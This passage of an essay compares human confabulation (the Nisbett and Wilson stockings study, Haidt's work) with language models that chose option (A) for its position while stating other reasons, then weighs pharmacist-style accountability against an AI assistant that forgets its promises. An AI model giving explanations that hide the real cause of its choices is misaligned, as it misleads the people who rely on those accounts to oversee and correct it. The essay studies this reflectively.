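People are often wrong about their own reasons, so it may seem unfair to demand faithful explanations from machines. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but almost all denied that its position had influenced them. This experiment closely resembles the test in which language models picked option (A) because of its position and gave other reasons. Smith discusses similar work by Jonathan Haidt, who found that people often justify their moral views with reasons they think of afterwards. She replies that we can still ask people to defend their attitudes, even if they never consciously considered the reasons.

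The comparison holds in one important respect, which is that people can be held accountable even when their own explanations are unreliable. When a pharmacist makes a mistake, a disciplinary panel will usually trust the prescription and the witnesses more than her account of her reasons. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that an AI system could never be accountable. A model's mistakes may even be easier to investigate, because an investigator can rerun the model four hundred times without the leaflet but can't rerun the pharmacist's decision.

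The comparison fails when we ask what the account is for. The pharmacist will remember the hearing when she dispenses medicines the next day. She can promise to check the date on every leaflet, and she can lose her licence if she breaks that promise. The assistant can write the same promise, but the next conversation will start without it unless someone has saved it. If the provider then replaces the model, only the hospital and the companies involved will still be there to keep the promise.
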